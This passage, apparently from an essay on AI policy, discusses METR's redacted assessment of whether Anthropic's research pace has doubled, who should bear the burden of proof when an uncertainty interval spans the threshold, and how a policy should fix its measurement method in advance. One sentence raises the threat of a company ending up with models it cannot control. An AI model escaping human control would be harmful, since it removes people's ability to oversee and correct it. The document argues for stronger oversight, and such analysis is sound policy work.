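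McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR is worried about. This is a serious argument against publishing training methods, but a weaker one against letting a second independent group see the same evidence in confidence, which could reveal mistakes without giving competitors any instructions. thezvi goes further and supports a subpoena from Congress for the full report.

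### Who should bear the burden of proof

If an interval includes the threshold, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the interval always has the same proportions as METR's, with its upper end at 1.47 times the estimate and its lower end at 0.79 times. If Anthropic has to show that its pace has not doubled, it must act once the estimate exceeds about 1.4, because the upper end then passes 2. If others have to show that the pace has doubled, the company need not act until the estimate reaches about 2.5. An estimate of 1.9 would therefore require action under the first rule but not the second.

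It is better to put the burden of proof on the company, because it holds the data and can narrow the interval by collecting more or letting more people check them. If outsiders had to prove that the threshold had been crossed, the company would benefit from imprecise measurements and from every redaction. Preparing too late is also worse than preparing too early, as it was for biological weapons, because a company that prepares too late could have models it cannot control.

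As in the biology case, a vague measurement could then force a company into expensive precautions. This objection has some force if crossing the threshold means stopping development, especially since competitors might continue, but much less if the company must first strengthen security and testing. A policy could require these preparations when the upper end of the interval passes 2, and reserve the most expensive measures for when the estimate itself passes 2.

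The company has to fix the method in advance, like the margin in an equivalence test, because analyses that mostly fit about equally well gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The policy would have to name the index and the comparison period, and either specify how to separate AI's contribution from other causes or state that it counts all acceleration. It would also have to set a date for the decision, because if the pace has doubled, six months spent waiting for more data allow as much progress as a year did before.
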